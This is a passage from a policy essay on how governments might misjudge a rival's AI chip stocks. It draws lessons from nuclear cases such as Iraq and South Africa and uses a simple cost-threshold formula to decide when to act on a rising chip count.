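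Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Readers who expect superintelligence within a few years may therefore accept the monitoring of researchers as the lesser evil, while those who think it is distant or impossible will see the state policing mathematics for no benefit.

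### The costs of reading a count as too much or too little

Iraq is an example of both errors. Before 1991 inspectors thought it had too little fissile material to worry about, and it nearly built a bomb. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that it was rebuilding its program, partly because it was buying aluminum tubes that they took for centrifuge parts. The tubes were for rockets, and after the 2003 invasion investigators found that Iraq had not restarted the program. The earlier failure probably made the later one more likely, because nobody wanted to underestimate Iraq again.

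Overestimates can occasionally do some good. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, expected in the early 1960s that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. He thought the cost of a weapon might then fall by a factor of two to five, allowing many more states to build one. By 1973 only China and, by most accounts, Israel had acquired them. But fear that nuclear weapons would spread widely pushed the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helped prevent that spread.

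With AI, a government that overestimates what a rival can do with its chips may speed up its own program, cut corners on safety, or attack a data center that was serving a chatbot. If it underestimates the rival, it may believe it has years to spare. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the last two American administrations made the second mistake, treating chips as a lasting chokepoint while DeepSeek and others improved their models through better use of memory and artificially generated data. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but recommends adding limits on training compute, controls on what users can do with finished models, and checks on who rents access through the cloud. These measures would make evasion harder for a customer but would do little about a state that runs its own models on its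 own chips.

The two errors also differ in how easily a government can undo them. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and let inspectors check its records and its uranium. According to *The Closing Window*, there is no known way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte, and ordinary training scatters many copies across different chips. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends acting early, before anyone can see a point of no return. This is a reasonable argument for inexpensive measures such as keeping track of chips. It is a weaker argument for a full halt, because one could make it in any year, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

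How sure an official needs to be depends on what the official plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival really has the dangerous capability, *L* the loss from ignoring it, and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm. If the action works, it is worthwhile when:

***p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*)**

Suppose that ignoring a real danger would cost 100 units. The other costs here are invented too:

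| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an inspection | 1 | 1% |
| Tighten export controls | 10 | 9% |
| Attack a data center | 100 | 50% |

An unexplained rise in a rival's chip count could easily justify requesting an inspection, but it could hardly justify an attack, since most large stocks of chips have an innocent explanation. A fall in the count should not lead anyone to cancel an inspection, because the rival may have learned to do more with fewer chips.
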